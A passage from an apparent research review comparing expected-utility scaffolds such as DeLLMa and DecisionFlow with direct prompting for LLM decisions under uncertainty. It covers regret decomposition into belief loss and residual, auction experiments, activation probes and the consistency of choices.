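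The experiment didn't include DeLLMa running on o1-preview itself, which would have been the most useful comparison. If each of the ten calls per decision cost as much as a direct answer, this would have cost about $2 a problem, or $500 for both sets. Without it, the experiment can't show whether o1-preview needed a scaffold or would have benefited from this one.

### DeLLMa on a newer model

Chen and colleagues published a comparison in 2025 within one newer model, GPT-4o, though it isn't a reasoning model. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on farming, then on stocks.

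| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 27.5 / 27.5 | 50.8 / 26.7 |
| DeLLMa-Pairs | 70.0 / 61.7 | 27.5 / 34.2 |
| DeLLMa-Top1 | 66.7 / 62.5 | 44.2 / 26.7 |
| DecisionFlow | 74.5 / 65.6 | 76.7 / 64.7 |

On the farming problems, moving to GPT-4o raised the plain prompt's score from 33 correct answers to 61 and lowered DeLLMa-Pairs' score from 84 to 33. Top1 got 53 right with GPT-4o. On stocks, the plain prompt tied with Top1 and still got nine fewer problems right than Pairs.

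Chen and colleagues don't explain this collapse. They took the GPT-4 figures for DeLLMa from the original results, so the GPT-4o figures presumably come from their own run, but they say very little about it. Their appendix includes the zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompts for both sets of problems, but not the DeLLMa prompts. They don't give the number of sampled states or describe how the program parsed GPT-4o's rankings, and their breakdown by number of options omits DeLLMa with GPT-4o.

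A small sample probably doesn't fully explain the low DeLLMa scores, since the method scored 60.0% on farming with GPT-4 and only 16 states per option. The 4,096-token limit that Chen and colleagues set for every method may not have mattered either, because DeLLMa averages about 2,000 tokens a call on a four-fruit problem. A fault in reading the rankings would better explain the results, since three of the four DeLLMa scores are close to what guessing would produce, as if the fitted utilities contained no information about the options.

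GPT-4o may also have been bad at ranking 32 imagined futures. If the lower ranks were mostly invented, Top1, which uses only the top choice from each ranking, should have done better than Pairs. It did on farming, but on stocks, where Liu and colleagues thought invented ranks were the bigger problem, Pairs did better.

This is weak evidence that DeLLMa fails on newer models until someone repeats the run and publishes the rankings, but it gives developers good reason to retest a scaffold after changing the underlying model.

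DecisionFlow beat the plain prompt on GPT-4o by 26 points on farming and 38 on stocks, so the reversal on that model concerns one scaffold, not scaffolds in general. With GPT-4, DecisionFlow's leads were 47 and 38 points. Its lead was therefore nearly half smaller with the newer model on farming but the same on stocks, which gives some support, on one of the two tasks, to the idea that scaffolds matter less as models improve. Qwen2.5 7B, the smallest of the five models whose size is public, was the only model that did worse on farming with DecisionFlow than with a plain prompt, and the argument from capability doesn't predict that.

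DecisionFlow's ablations partly support direct prompting. Without its scoring and filtering steps, GPT-4o's accuracy on farming was 18.3%, far below the 50.8% it reached with a plain prompt. On the triage scenarios, the reduced version averaged 50.8%, against 55.0% for zero-shot prompting and 67.0% for chain of thought. Breaking up the problem seems to have lowered accuracy in a way that the missing steps would have corrected. The reduced version did far better than the plain prompt on stocks, so an incomplete scaffold doesn't always hurt, but it can be much worse than none.

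*PlanU* (2025) includes another retest of DeLLMa, on Mistral-7B, a small model. The task was a version of Blocksworld in which the model rearranges blocks into a target pattern using moves with partly random results. DeLLMa beat chain of thought and Tree of Thoughts on two-step tasks, but its performance fell sharply as the number of steps grew. This is unsurprising, since the researchers treated each whole plan as a single decision, so DeLLMa received no feedback on the results of its moves.

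A single search of preprints found no test of a DeLLMa-type scaffold on a 2026 reasoning model, though a wider search might find one. The closest evidence is Marom's film experiment, in which a utility formula in the prompt still improved GPT-5.4's recommendations, though perhaps only by making the request clearer. The rest of the evidence on whether strong models stop benefiting from this kind of help comes from other tasks.

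### Rules that outlast the mistakes they prevent

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, reports a reversal much like the one the argument predicts, which he calls the prompting inversion. He tested three prompts on three OpenAI models using GSM8K, a standard collection of school maths word problems. The first prompt was the bare question, and the second added an instruction to think step by step. The third told the model that it was a pure mathematical reasoning engine and must use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, not outside common sense.

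| Prompt | GPT-4o mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.00% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.36% |
| Strict rules | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.00% |

One problem shows how the rules could help. A hostess has invited 16 people and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. The correct answer is 12 bags. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it allowed for the absent guests twice and got 9, but under the strict rules it took the wording literally and got 12.

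The same literalness hurt GPT-5. One problem describes a phone as "two times older" than a one-year-old phone, meaning it is two years old. Under the strict rules, GPT-5 added two years to one and got three. Khan concludes that rules that stop a weaker model from relying on faulty common sense can also stop a stronger model from using reliable common sense.

His results support a milder claim, that the strict rules no longer helped GPT-5 but did no worse than asking directly. On the full benchmark, it got 1,238 problems right both with the bare question and with the strict rules. It got 1,269 right with the step-by-step prompt, so even GPT-5 benefited from a little structure.

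The advantage on GPT-4o is also uncertain. It amounts to four problems out of 100, with one run of each. Khan attributes it to mistakes that the rules prevented, but two of his examples don't fit. In one, the step-by-step answer was correct. In the other, the sequence is 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, which rises by 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the natural next term is 17. GPT-4o gave that answer with the step-by-step prompt, but it was marked wrong because the rule stated in the problem, which doesn't match the sequence, gives 18. The GPT-5 columns may also describe a different model, since the version name in the paper includes a date from October 2024, months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

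The analogy with decision scaffolds is loose. School maths problems involve no uncertainty, and the strict rules forbid outside knowledge, whereas DeLLMa asks the model to forecast with whatever it knows. But in both cases, a rule may stay in use after it is no longer needed. Liu and colleagues designed DeLLMa for models that echo the tone of a market report. If a newer model doesn't do that, DeLLMa will still replace its judgment with independent factors and a ranking.

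### Changing the choice instead of the reasoning

If a directly prompted model misses something in the problem, a designer could present the problem better and still leave the decision to the model. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compares this approach with prompts that ask for more reasoning, using an auction and a school-matching procedure in which the best action is known. Neither involves an expected-utility scaffold, but both show how different kinds of help affect a model's direct decisions.

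In the auction, three bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth $34 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is $30, bidding $34 wins the item for $30, while bidding $29 misses a gain of $4. If the highest rival bid is $36, winning would mean paying more than the item is worth. Bidding $34 is therefore at least as good as any other bid whatever the rivals do, so the bidder doesn't need to predict their bids.

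The main experiments used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, which the researchers chose because they still make mistakes on such tasks. All four bid too low on average, by between $0.50 and $5.30. The researchers then changed the format so that the price rose and each bidder only had to decide whether to stay or leave. The average shortfall fell to between $0.10 and $1.20, although the bidders got no new information about the item or about when their rivals dropped out.

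The other changes kept the sealed bid and altered only the prompt. In the matching task, four students rank four schools, and an honest ranking is always best. The error there is the share of school pairs that a student ranks in the wrong order.

| Addition to the prompt | Auction: average distance from true value | Matching: pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.20 | 4.2% |
| Set out the possible outcomes | $1.29 | 1.7% |
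| Explain why honesty is safe | $1.95 | 0.2% |
| Ask for the worst case of each bid | $3.07 | – |
| Ask what others will do | $3.93 | 5.1% |
| Ask what others expect the model to do | $3.87 | 9.1% |
| Ask it to plan one rejection ahead | – | 7.8% |
| Ask it to plan two rejections ahead | – | 5.1% |

The auction baseline varies between comparisons, from $3.16 to $3.24. The two improvements in the auction are significant on their own, but not at the usual 5% level after a correction for all twenty prompts. The harm from asking what others will do remains significant after that correction, but a stricter check that treats each model as a single observation doesn't confirm it.

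Most of the additions that helped gave the model a useful fact, such as that its bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays, while most of those that hurt asked it to think about more things. This doesn't clearly count against DeLLMa, which also starts by asking for forecasts, because the best bid here doesn't depend on any forecast, whereas a farmer has to form some view of next year's harvest. Zhu, Shah and Parkes expect that planning and beliefs may become useful in tasks where no single strategy is best regardless of what others do.

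Their findings on explanations give less support to direct prompting. Each bid came with a short written plan, which the researchers scored for content. Asking the model for the worst case raised the share of plans that included a discussion of it from 2% to 43%, with no detectable effect on the bids. Explaining why honesty is safe improved the bids, but the explanation appeared in none of the 600 plans. Someone judging these two prompts by the plans alone would have preferred the one with no detectable effect. Advocates of scaffolds say that a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to its decision. These results support them at least in part, because the plans were a poor guide to whether a prompt had improved the bids.

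The best support for asking directly comes from the stronger models in the study. With no help, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the ideal bid by an average of $0.03. The additions that had helped the older models did not change this figure, because there was almost nothing to improve.

However, some models did much worse when the rules were accurately reworded to say that the highest rival bid would set a bidder's "price to win", and that a winner would pay that price. Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from $0 to $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $0.12 to $2.24. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected, and the older models did about as well with either wording.

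Claude Sonnet 5's errors came from 145 plans, most of them written under the new wording. These plans correctly derived the best strategy for a different auction, in which winners pay their own bids. With three bidders, that strategy is to bid two thirds of the item's value, or about $22.67 for an item worth $34. A program with the right payment rule built in would avoid this mistake, but a scaffold that asked the model to work out the payoffs from the same description might well repeat it.

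## Do the errors lie in the beliefs or in the choice?

A program that makes the choice for the model would have corrected DecisionFlow's mistake of recommending the lower-scoring strategy, but not Claude Sonnet 5's bids, which would have been right in a different type of auction. Grading only the final answer doesn't show which kind of mistake a model is making.

### Splitting the regret

Sun and colleagues separate the two kinds by asking the model for a probability p̂ in one conversation and an action â, under stated costs, in another. With a(p̂) as the belief-implied action, and a\* still the best action under the true probability p\*, total regret has two parts:

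Belief loss = L(a(p̂), p\*) − L(a\*, p\*)

Optimisation residual = L(â, p\*) − L(a(p̂), p\*)

When the two are added, the belief-implied action cancels out, leaving the total regret.

An expected-utility program given the model's stated probability and the right costs would choose the belief-implied action. Belief loss is therefore the regret of the program's choice, and total regret is the regret of the model's own choice. Replacing the model's choice with the program's removes the residual, which is the difference between the two, but leaves the belief loss unchanged.

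That is not always an improvement, because the residual can be negative. Suppose that missing an event carries a loss of 3 and taking a needless precaution carries a loss of 1. If the event has probability p, the expected loss is 1 − p with the precaution and 3p without it, so the precaution is better when p is above 0.25. If the true probability is 0.30, the expected loss is 0.7 with the precaution and 0.9 without it.

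| Model reports | Model's choice | Total regret | Belief loss | Residual | Effect of calculating instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Do nothing | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Corrects the choice |
| 0.20 | Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| 0.20 | Take the precaution | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | Makes a right choice wrong |

In the last row, the model acts correctly although its reported probability implies that it shouldn't. It may have used a better estimate when choosing than when reporting, or it may take the precaution every time out of caution. Always taking the precaution would give the right choice here but the wrong one wherever the true probability was below 0.25, so only an average over many cases can distinguish the two explanations.

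Sun and colleagues also count errors as "belief loss" when the question failed to bring out information the model would otherwise have used. A program has to work with the reported number, so the cause of the error doesn't affect its result.

### A benchmark with known probabilities

Sun and colleagues built artificial problems in which they knew the true probability. The model sees a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, followed by a new case. The chance of a positive outcome depends only on how many features are present, and the table has 50 past cases for each possible number. In a problem with no features, the model only has to count the positives among 50 rows, while a problem with five features gives it 300 rows to interpret. It makes each choice under nine pairs of costs, which set the threshold for acting from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

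When GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned, their regret was zero with no features or one. With three features, each model's regret was 0.005, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible, and all of it was belief loss. The table shows some of the results with five features.

| Model and reasoning level | Total regret | Belief loss | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
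| GPT-5.5, none | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, medium | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, none | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, high | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, minimal | 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, none | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

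With reasoning off or at its minimum, the residual is the larger part for most of these models, and a program would have removed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an exception, since it did about as well without reasoning as with it. Qwen 3.6 is at the other extreme. A model with a settled probability should act when the threshold is below that probability and not when it is above. Qwen's nine choices broke this pattern in 55% of the five-feature cases, so no single probability could explain them.

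The belief-loss column is surprisingly strong evidence for scaffolds. A program that calculated the best choice from the probabilities a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gave with minimal reasoning would have had a regret of 0.011. The lowest regret from choosing directly was 0.016, across 18 combinations of model and reasoning level that included larger models with more reasoning.

There are two reasons to discount this. First, Sun and colleagues showed each table to the model in five different orders and averaged the five reported probabilities, so a program with only one report would probably do worse. Second, the prompt omits the fact that only the number of features matters. The 50 rows with two of the five features are split among ten possible patterns, so only about five rows exactly match a new case with two features. A model that counts exact matches will therefore get a noisy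 answer even if it counts correctly.

The reasoning models seem to have used the frequency among exact matches. When Sun and colleagues took that frequency as the right answer, the regret of GPT-5.5 at medium effort fell from 0.021 to about zero. Flash Lite's belief loss fell from 0.022 to 0.003 with high reasoning but rose from 0.011 to 0.026 with minimal reasoning. So the apparent advantage of Flash Lite's probabilities with minimal reasoning depends on a rule that the models had to guess.

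A good statistician with five matching rows would also look at similar rows, so failing to do so is a real weakness. But the weakness is in reading evidence, and a program that maximises expected utility cannot correct it.

Gemini 3.5 Flash with high reasoning is a real example of the harmful case. Its own choices had a regret of 0.016, while choices calculated from its reported probabilities would have had a regret of 0.026. The residual of −0.010 ± 0.007 was the only clearly negative one among 18. A single such result could be chance, though the residual grows to about −0.020 when exact matches are the standard.

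### Choosing with the probability supplied

A positive residual could mean either that the model cannot apply the costs to a probability or that it applies them correctly to a different probability from the one it reported. To find out which, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 its own reported probabilities and asked it to choose.

| How GPT-5.5 chose | Agreement without reasoning | Agreement with medium reasoning |
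|---|---|---|
| From the evidence, in a separate conversation | 87.0% | 98.4% |
| From the evidence, after reporting a probability in the same conversation | 89.9% | 99.8% |
| From the probability alone, without the evidence | 87.7% | 100% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.5 applied the costs perfectly once it was given a probability, so the few mismatches between separate conversations probably arose because it used a different estimate in each. Without reasoning, it still chose against the supplied probability about one time in eight. This choice only requires comparing two products, such as 0.35 × 7 and 0.65 × 3, which a program would always do correctly. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the model partly ignored the supplied probability, but difficulty with the arithmetic is the simpler explanation.

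Agreement is also an incomplete measure because it doesn't reflect how much is lost in each mismatch. When models answered without reasoning, reporting a probability first raised agreement from 87.0% to 89.9%. But the average residual also rose, from 0.018 to 0.023, so the average loss per mismatch must have been larger.

### What training on each part changes

If a model's beliefs and choices came from the same underlying estimate, training either should improve both. Sun and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a higher reward more likely. They used the synthetic tables, short weather descriptions for deciding whether to issue a hail warning, and clinical notes for deciding whether to investigate an infection. For the last two, expert-designed Bayesian networks supplied the true probabilities.

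One version of the training rewarded accurate probabilities, another rewarded low-regret actions, and a third split the examples evenly between these two goals. In the fourth, sequential version, the model reported a probability and then chose an action in the same conversation. It received one reward for accuracy and another for choosing an action consistent with the probability it reported.

The table shows the change in regret when the model chose in a separate conversation, and the change when the choice was calculated from the model's stated belief. The second figure is the change in belief loss. A larger fall is better.

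| Training | Hail: model's own choice | Hail: calculated choice | Clinical: model's own choice | Clinical: calculated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs only | −0.024 | −0.125 | −0.025 | −0.079 |
| Decisions only | −0.184 | −0.020 | −0.180 | −0.035 |
| Half of each | −0.159 | −0.136 | −0.153 | −0.069 |
| Sequential | −0.008 | −0.136 | −0.042 | −0.076 |

Training on beliefs made the model much better at stating probabilities, but only slightly better at choosing when it couldn't see the probability it had stated. A program that chose using the stated probabilities would have turned the whole improvement into better decisions. Training on decisions taught the model to choose well but not to state probabilities well, perhaps because it learned to go directly from the evidence to an action. A program using this model's stated probabilities would have lost most of the improvement in its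 choices.

Developers may have trained a commercial model far more on answers than on probabilities. An expected-utility scaffold that helps one version of the model could make the next version's decisions worse if the model's direct choices have improved but the probabilities it reports have not.

Asking a model for its probability before its choice can also connect the two, without a program. When the belief-trained model did both in the same conversation, its regret on the hail task fell by 0.111, close to the 0.125 reduction that a program would have achieved. Even before training, Qwen3-8B chose better on all three tasks when it could see its own reported probability. On the synthetic task, the improvement was large enough to make the average residual negative, so a program would have done worse there than asking for a probability and then a choice.

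The decision training carried over to clinical problems with a third option, deferring the decision, so the model had learned more than a response to particular costs. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were broadly similar, but its most striking figure, a 0.228 increase in regret on the hail task after belief training, is unreliable. This is because the same row shows belief loss falling by 0.466 when the model chose in a separate conversation and by 0.053 when it chose in the same one, although the belief question was identical.

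### Actions that reveal more than the report

Outside artificial problems, nobody knows the true probability, but researchers can still check whether a model's actions contain information missing from the probabilities it reports. Suppose a model gives each of several patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses the disease in only some of them. If the diagnosed patients turn out to be ill more often than the others, the model has used information that the 30% estimate leaves out. A program given only the 30% estimate has to treat all these patients alike.

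Yamin and colleagues tested for this on four medical tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The first two used real patient data, and the other two used Bayesian networks built by a paediatric expert. GPT-5 (at minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout each judged 200 cases per task, five times each. For each case, the models gave a probability and, separately, chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

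In all 16 combinations of task and model, the model's action provided information about the true diagnosis that its stated probability did not. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't remove this extra information, which was usually small for the stronger models. Adding the action to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by 5% on average for GPT-5 at high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The reduction was statistically clear in only eight combinations.

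These results are evidence that a program can lose information, but they don't establish that the model has a better belief than the one it reports. If both answers are noisy readings of one estimate, the second will add information to the first even when the model has no further belief to report. Rounding to the nearest 10% would have the same effect. Averaging several reports might recover some of the missing information.

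The second test checked whether choices move in the right direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine combinations. In another six, choices may sometimes not have moved at all, and Llama 4 Scout's choices on fever moved the wrong way at some point. Neither test assumes particular utilities, so a model can pass both and still weigh the outcomes quite differently from the patient or doctor it is advising.

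*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* gives a more favourable picture of stated probabilities. For each of 500 cases in three areas, including kidney-disease screening and a game of hidden roles, the researchers asked 16 questions, 13 of which called for a decision. They then inferred the model's apparent belief in each case as a single number and used it to predict answers they had held back. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other answers. A program that used these stated probabilities would therefore lose little, but it would also have little to correct, because these models' choices already follow their beliefs closely.

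With weaker models, the stated probability was a poorer summary, and the choices fitted any single belief less well. This is a problem for scaffolds, because the models that most need help choosing may also give the program the worst inputs. The results for GPT-5.4 Mini and Flash Lite suggest this isn't always true, at least when the evidence is a table of numbers.

The same study shows how two answers can differ without any failure of logic. The researchers started five separate lines of reasoning about one case and asked for a probability several times from each. For the two models tested, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, the line of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A report and a choice from separate conversations may therefore rest on different arguments. When they do, calculating a choice from the report replaces one argument's conclusion with another's,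 which could be better or worse.

### Beliefs that don't reach the action

Two other studies examined models whose internal activations, the numbers a network computes while processing text, could be inspected. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play three kinds of game with hidden information. In the simplest, the model and an opponent each pick A or B in every round. The model sees the payoffs and all past moves but must infer how often the opponent plays each letter.

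The researchers asked the models for this estimate and also decoded one from the models' activations using a probe, a simple statistical model trained to predict the opponent's strategy. The decoded estimates were usually more accurate than the stated ones. A program that chose the best reply to the decoded estimate would have earned more than the model in about 95% of games. Llama's play closed only 34% of the gap between random and optimal play, and best replies to its decoded beliefs would have closed 96% of the remaining gap. The same pattern held for the stated beliefs, which an ordinary scaffold could obtain.

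The 95% figure includes gains of any size, and the comparison is with a model that always gives the worse move some probability. But the conclusion held when the researchers used only each model's most likely move. The games are also easier than they sound. If the payoffs are independent random numbers, then in half of all games one letter has the higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so the player needs no belief about the opponent. In the example prompt, B's payoff is 9.6 or 7.9, depending on the opponent's move, while A's is 4.2 or 4.4. Much of the shortfall must therefore be a failure to compare payoffs, which is the easiest error for a program to fix.

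Sobotka and colleagues then wrote the decoded belief into the prompt and let the model choose. This changed the choices considerably but didn't reliably raise the payoffs. One obstacle was a preference for the letter A. For example, Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best reply, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best. Stating the belief reduced this bias but didn't remove it.

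This is close to the arrangement in the Belief-State Engine, where a program supplies the belief and the model acts on it. These results count against that arrangement for models that answer immediately. The prompt told the models to reply with only a single letter, so they had no room to write out a calculation. GPT-5.5's perfect agreement when it reasoned from a supplied probability suggests that the arrangement can work when a capable model has that room. In the games, GPT-5.4 Mini largely closed the gap with two possible moves, but not with three.

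The other study found that a model can describe its surroundings correctly and still take a wrong step. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, placed gpt-oss-20b in a small maze drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They analysed 3,194 decisions. Their main measure is the gap between each move and the best move, given the belief decoded from the model's activations and the preferences inferred from its behaviour. The gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, even though the decoded location became less precise.

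Those two numbers are hard to interpret because Okcu and colleagues inferred the preferences separately for each condition, and the inferred preferences predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after. Random guessing among the four directions would get 25% right. Some of the measured gap could therefore come from poor estimates of the model's preferences.

Their observations during reasoning are more direct. They interrupted the model at intervals to see which move it favoured, and for some decisions they also asked whether there was a wall on each side, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The model switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those switches. In three other cases, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway.

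The three collisions are clear failures to use a known fact, though there are only three and the reports came from separate queries. The 66 switches are less clear. None of the six answers gives the route to the key or the goal, so a model could get all six right without having worked out where to go. The whole maze was visible and the result of every move was certain, so a program that averages over uncertain states would have had no uncertainty to work with. An ordinary route-finding program would have solved the problem.

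Okcu and colleagues also found that they could often change the move a model favoured by adding one sentence to its reasoning stating that its second-choice move was correct. The favoured move changed in 62.5% of cases even when the model had put at least 95% probability on the move it would eventually have made, and in every case when it had put less than 70% on that move. A neutral sentence changed the favoured move less than 10% of the time. Added text can't directly change how a program makes the final choice, although it may change the probabilities the program receives from the model.

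### When a calculation is worth adding

A calculation should help when the model can estimate the probabilities but applies the costs badly. Models that skip reasoning to save money or time are the most likely to benefit. For those with large residuals in the benchmark, doing the calculation in a few lines of code would have removed more than half of the regret.

An expected-utility scaffold should do almost nothing when a model already chooses in line with its reports, as GPT-5.5 did with reasoning, and it can't help when the report and the choice share the same mistake. If the reports contain hardly any information, calculating from them exactly gains little. This fits the finding in DeLLMa that GPT-4 did almost as well with equal probabilities as with its own forecasts. The average residual can also be near zero when many decisions change, if some get better and others get worse. For GPT-5.4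 Mini with medium reasoning, the residual was 0.000 with a margin of 0.005, which shows at most that gains and losses roughly cancelled.

An expected-utility scaffold is most likely to worsen decisions when the model's direct choice draws on evidence that its stated probabilities leave out. That could happen after training that rewards good decisions and ignores stated probabilities, or when the question about probability is too narrow to cover the evidence the model uses. Results for Gemini 3.5 Flash show that reasoning ability doesn't prevent this problem. It may even make the problem more likely, because a scaffold has more room to worsen the decisions of a model that already chooses well.

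A developer can check this without knowing any true probabilities. Once the outcomes are known, the developer can add up the actual losses from the calculated choice and from the model's own choice, and see which total is lower. Only the cases where the two choices differ matter, because identical choices have the same consequences. If GPT-5.5's agreement rates carried over, collecting 100 disagreements would take about 770 decisions without reasoning and more than 6,000 with it. A farmer who plants once a year, or a hospital that adopts a new model every few months, could not collect 6,000 decisions.

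The check also requires agreement on the utility of each outcome. Sun and colleagues stated the utilities in every prompt, so a bad choice could not be due to a wrong utility. In DeLLMa, the model also supplies the utilities, and if they shift with the wording of the question, the decision will reflect that shift even when the calculation is exact.

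## Does explicit calculation make decisions more consistent?

A program that calculates expected utility always makes the same choice from the same numbers. But a model usually supplies some of those numbers, and its answers can change, so the choice can change too. A user may want the same choice when they repeat a question, when they reword it, and when two different sequences of events justify the same belief. They may also want the model's choices to fit preferences that it or they have stated. Researchers have tested all four kinds of consistency, mostly on models that choose without a scaffold.

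### What the calculation guarantees

An expected-utility program can't rank avocados above apples, apples above pears and pears above avocados, because it ranks all the options by a single number. A model that answers directly might rank them that way, and it might also give different answers to the same question.

The program's guarantees apply only once the inputs are fixed. In the example with two crops, avocados are the better choice when the probability of a good year is above 4/7. Suppose a model's forecast varies from run to run around 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.05. In about 28% of runs, the forecast will fall below 4/7 and the program will choose apples. Two runs will disagree about 41% of the time, so a model that always answers "avocados" when asked directly would be more consistent than the scaffold. If 0.60 is the true probability, choosing apples is only slightly worse,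 because the expected values are 68 for avocados and 66 for apples. Small variations in a forecast change the choice only when the options are almost equally good, but larger variations can change it even when one option is much better.

DeLLMa adds randomness because its program samples possible futures. Even if the forecast were exactly 0.60 every time, in about 31% of runs a sample of 64 years would contain too few good years to favour avocados. A developer could make the choice repeatable by fixing the random seed, but the choice would still depend on which sample that seed produced. Calculating expected utility over every possible state would remove this randomness, but that only works when there are few enough states to list.

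### Asking the same question again

The self-consistency baseline in Liu and colleagues' study offers some indirect evidence about repeatability. A majority vote over five answers scored the same as a single answer on farming and slightly lower on stocks. GPT-4's complete failure on the problems with five fruits also suggests that its mistakes were stable, although equal scores don't prove that the answers were the same. Its problem on the farming task seems to have been repeated errors rather than varying answers, so a scaffold that only made its answers more repeatable would not have helped.

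The evidence on scaffolds comes from reruns rather than planned tests. DeLLMa's farming score apparently differed by four problems between two runs, and more of its answers may have changed, since an answer that became correct would offset one that became wrong. Chattopadhayay and Halder reran their Belief-State Engine on the simulated network and got a mean return of 6.1, against −2.8 in the main run. The rerun had fewer episodes and both averages are very uncertain, but the results also differed on episodes with the same random seeds, as they had on Tiger.

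A developer can make the inputs more consistent by averaging several reports, but this works much better when each report comes from a separate line of reasoning. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found that the line of reasoning accounted for roughly half of the variance in reports. With an even split, averaging five reports from one line reduces the standard deviation by only 23%, compared with 55% for five reports from separate lines.

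### Rewording the question

The same study tested whether models act at the same probability when only the wording of the instructions changes. It worded its equivalent instructions as a probability threshold, a ratio of costs or a bet, with implied thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

The researchers inferred the model's apparent belief from its answers and expressed it on the same scale as the probabilities it reported. For each wording, they estimated how the model's chance of acting rose with that belief. Its threshold in practice was the belief at which it was equally likely to act or not. Comparing these thresholds distinguishes inconsistency from failure to follow the instructions. If the instructions imply a threshold of 5%, a model whose threshold is 10% under all three wordings is consistent but doesn't follow them. A model with thresholds of 5%, 8% and 15% is inconsistent and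 follows the instructions under only one wording.

Of the three models the researchers compared in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, came closest to the instructed thresholds, and changing the wording made little difference. The weaker models, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B, followed the thresholds less closely, and the probability at which they acted varied systematically with the wording. Models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action. The researchers don't call this irrational, because someone who dislikes risk would also be more cautious about a bet.

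They also checked whether they could predict a model's choices under one wording from its behaviour under the other two. For the most capable models, the predictions were highly accurate, even when the new choices came from a different subject area. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than those based on examples of the same wording. A developer who tests a weak model with one wording therefore learns less about how it will respond to another.

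An expected-utility program would remove these differences if it received the same probability and costs each time. The wording of the instructions no longer matters to the choice if a person enters the costs as numbers, but it can still affect the costs if the model has to extract them from the text, as it affected Claude Sonnet 5's auction bids. The researchers tested only models making the choice themselves, so their results don't show how often a scaffold would make such mistakes.

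### Different histories, the same belief

Chattopadhayay and Halder also tested whether GPT-4o acts the same way after different histories that justify the same belief. In the Tiger problem, for example, hearing "left, right, left" justifies the same belief as hearing "left" once. They looked for pairs of such histories and asked GPT-4o to choose several times after each. They measured the difference between the two sets of choices with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the action frequencies are identical and about 0.693 when the two sets have no action in common.

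They planned to use 200 pairs per task and 32 choices per history, but used only 24 pairs and five choices per history. All 24 pairs came from the network task because the Tiger runs produced none that qualified.

| Version of GPT-4o | Median divergence | Middle half of results |
|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| Belief written in words | 0.043 | 0 to 0.693 |
| Exact belief from the engine | 0 | 0 to 0.229 |

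Chattopadhayay and Halder conclude that a belief written in words makes behaviour less consistent than an exact one. The medians are weak evidence for this. With only five choices per history, a single different choice out of ten produces a divergence of 0.075, which is already larger than the median of 0.043. The upper ends of the ranges are more informative, because in at least a quarter of its results the version with a written belief took entirely different actions after the two histories.

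The most consistent of the three versions had no belief. It received only the latest observation, so earlier events couldn't influence it, but it also couldn't build up evidence. It broke into the fewest machines on average.

In the engine, two histories with the same belief produce the same prompt, so any difference between the choices must come from GPT-4o answering that prompt differently. The engine therefore replaces inconsistency across histories with inconsistency across repeated runs. A program choosing from the same belief would have zero divergence on every pair, as long as it had a fixed rule for ties.

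Low divergence isn't always desirable in this task either. The engine's model of the network ignores failed attacks, so it can assign the same belief to two histories even if an attack on a machine failed in only one of them. A sensible agent might try a different machine after the failure, and the measure would count this as inconsistency. Some of the divergence in the version with a written belief could therefore reflect information that the "exact" belief leaves out.

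### Do stated preferences guide behaviour?

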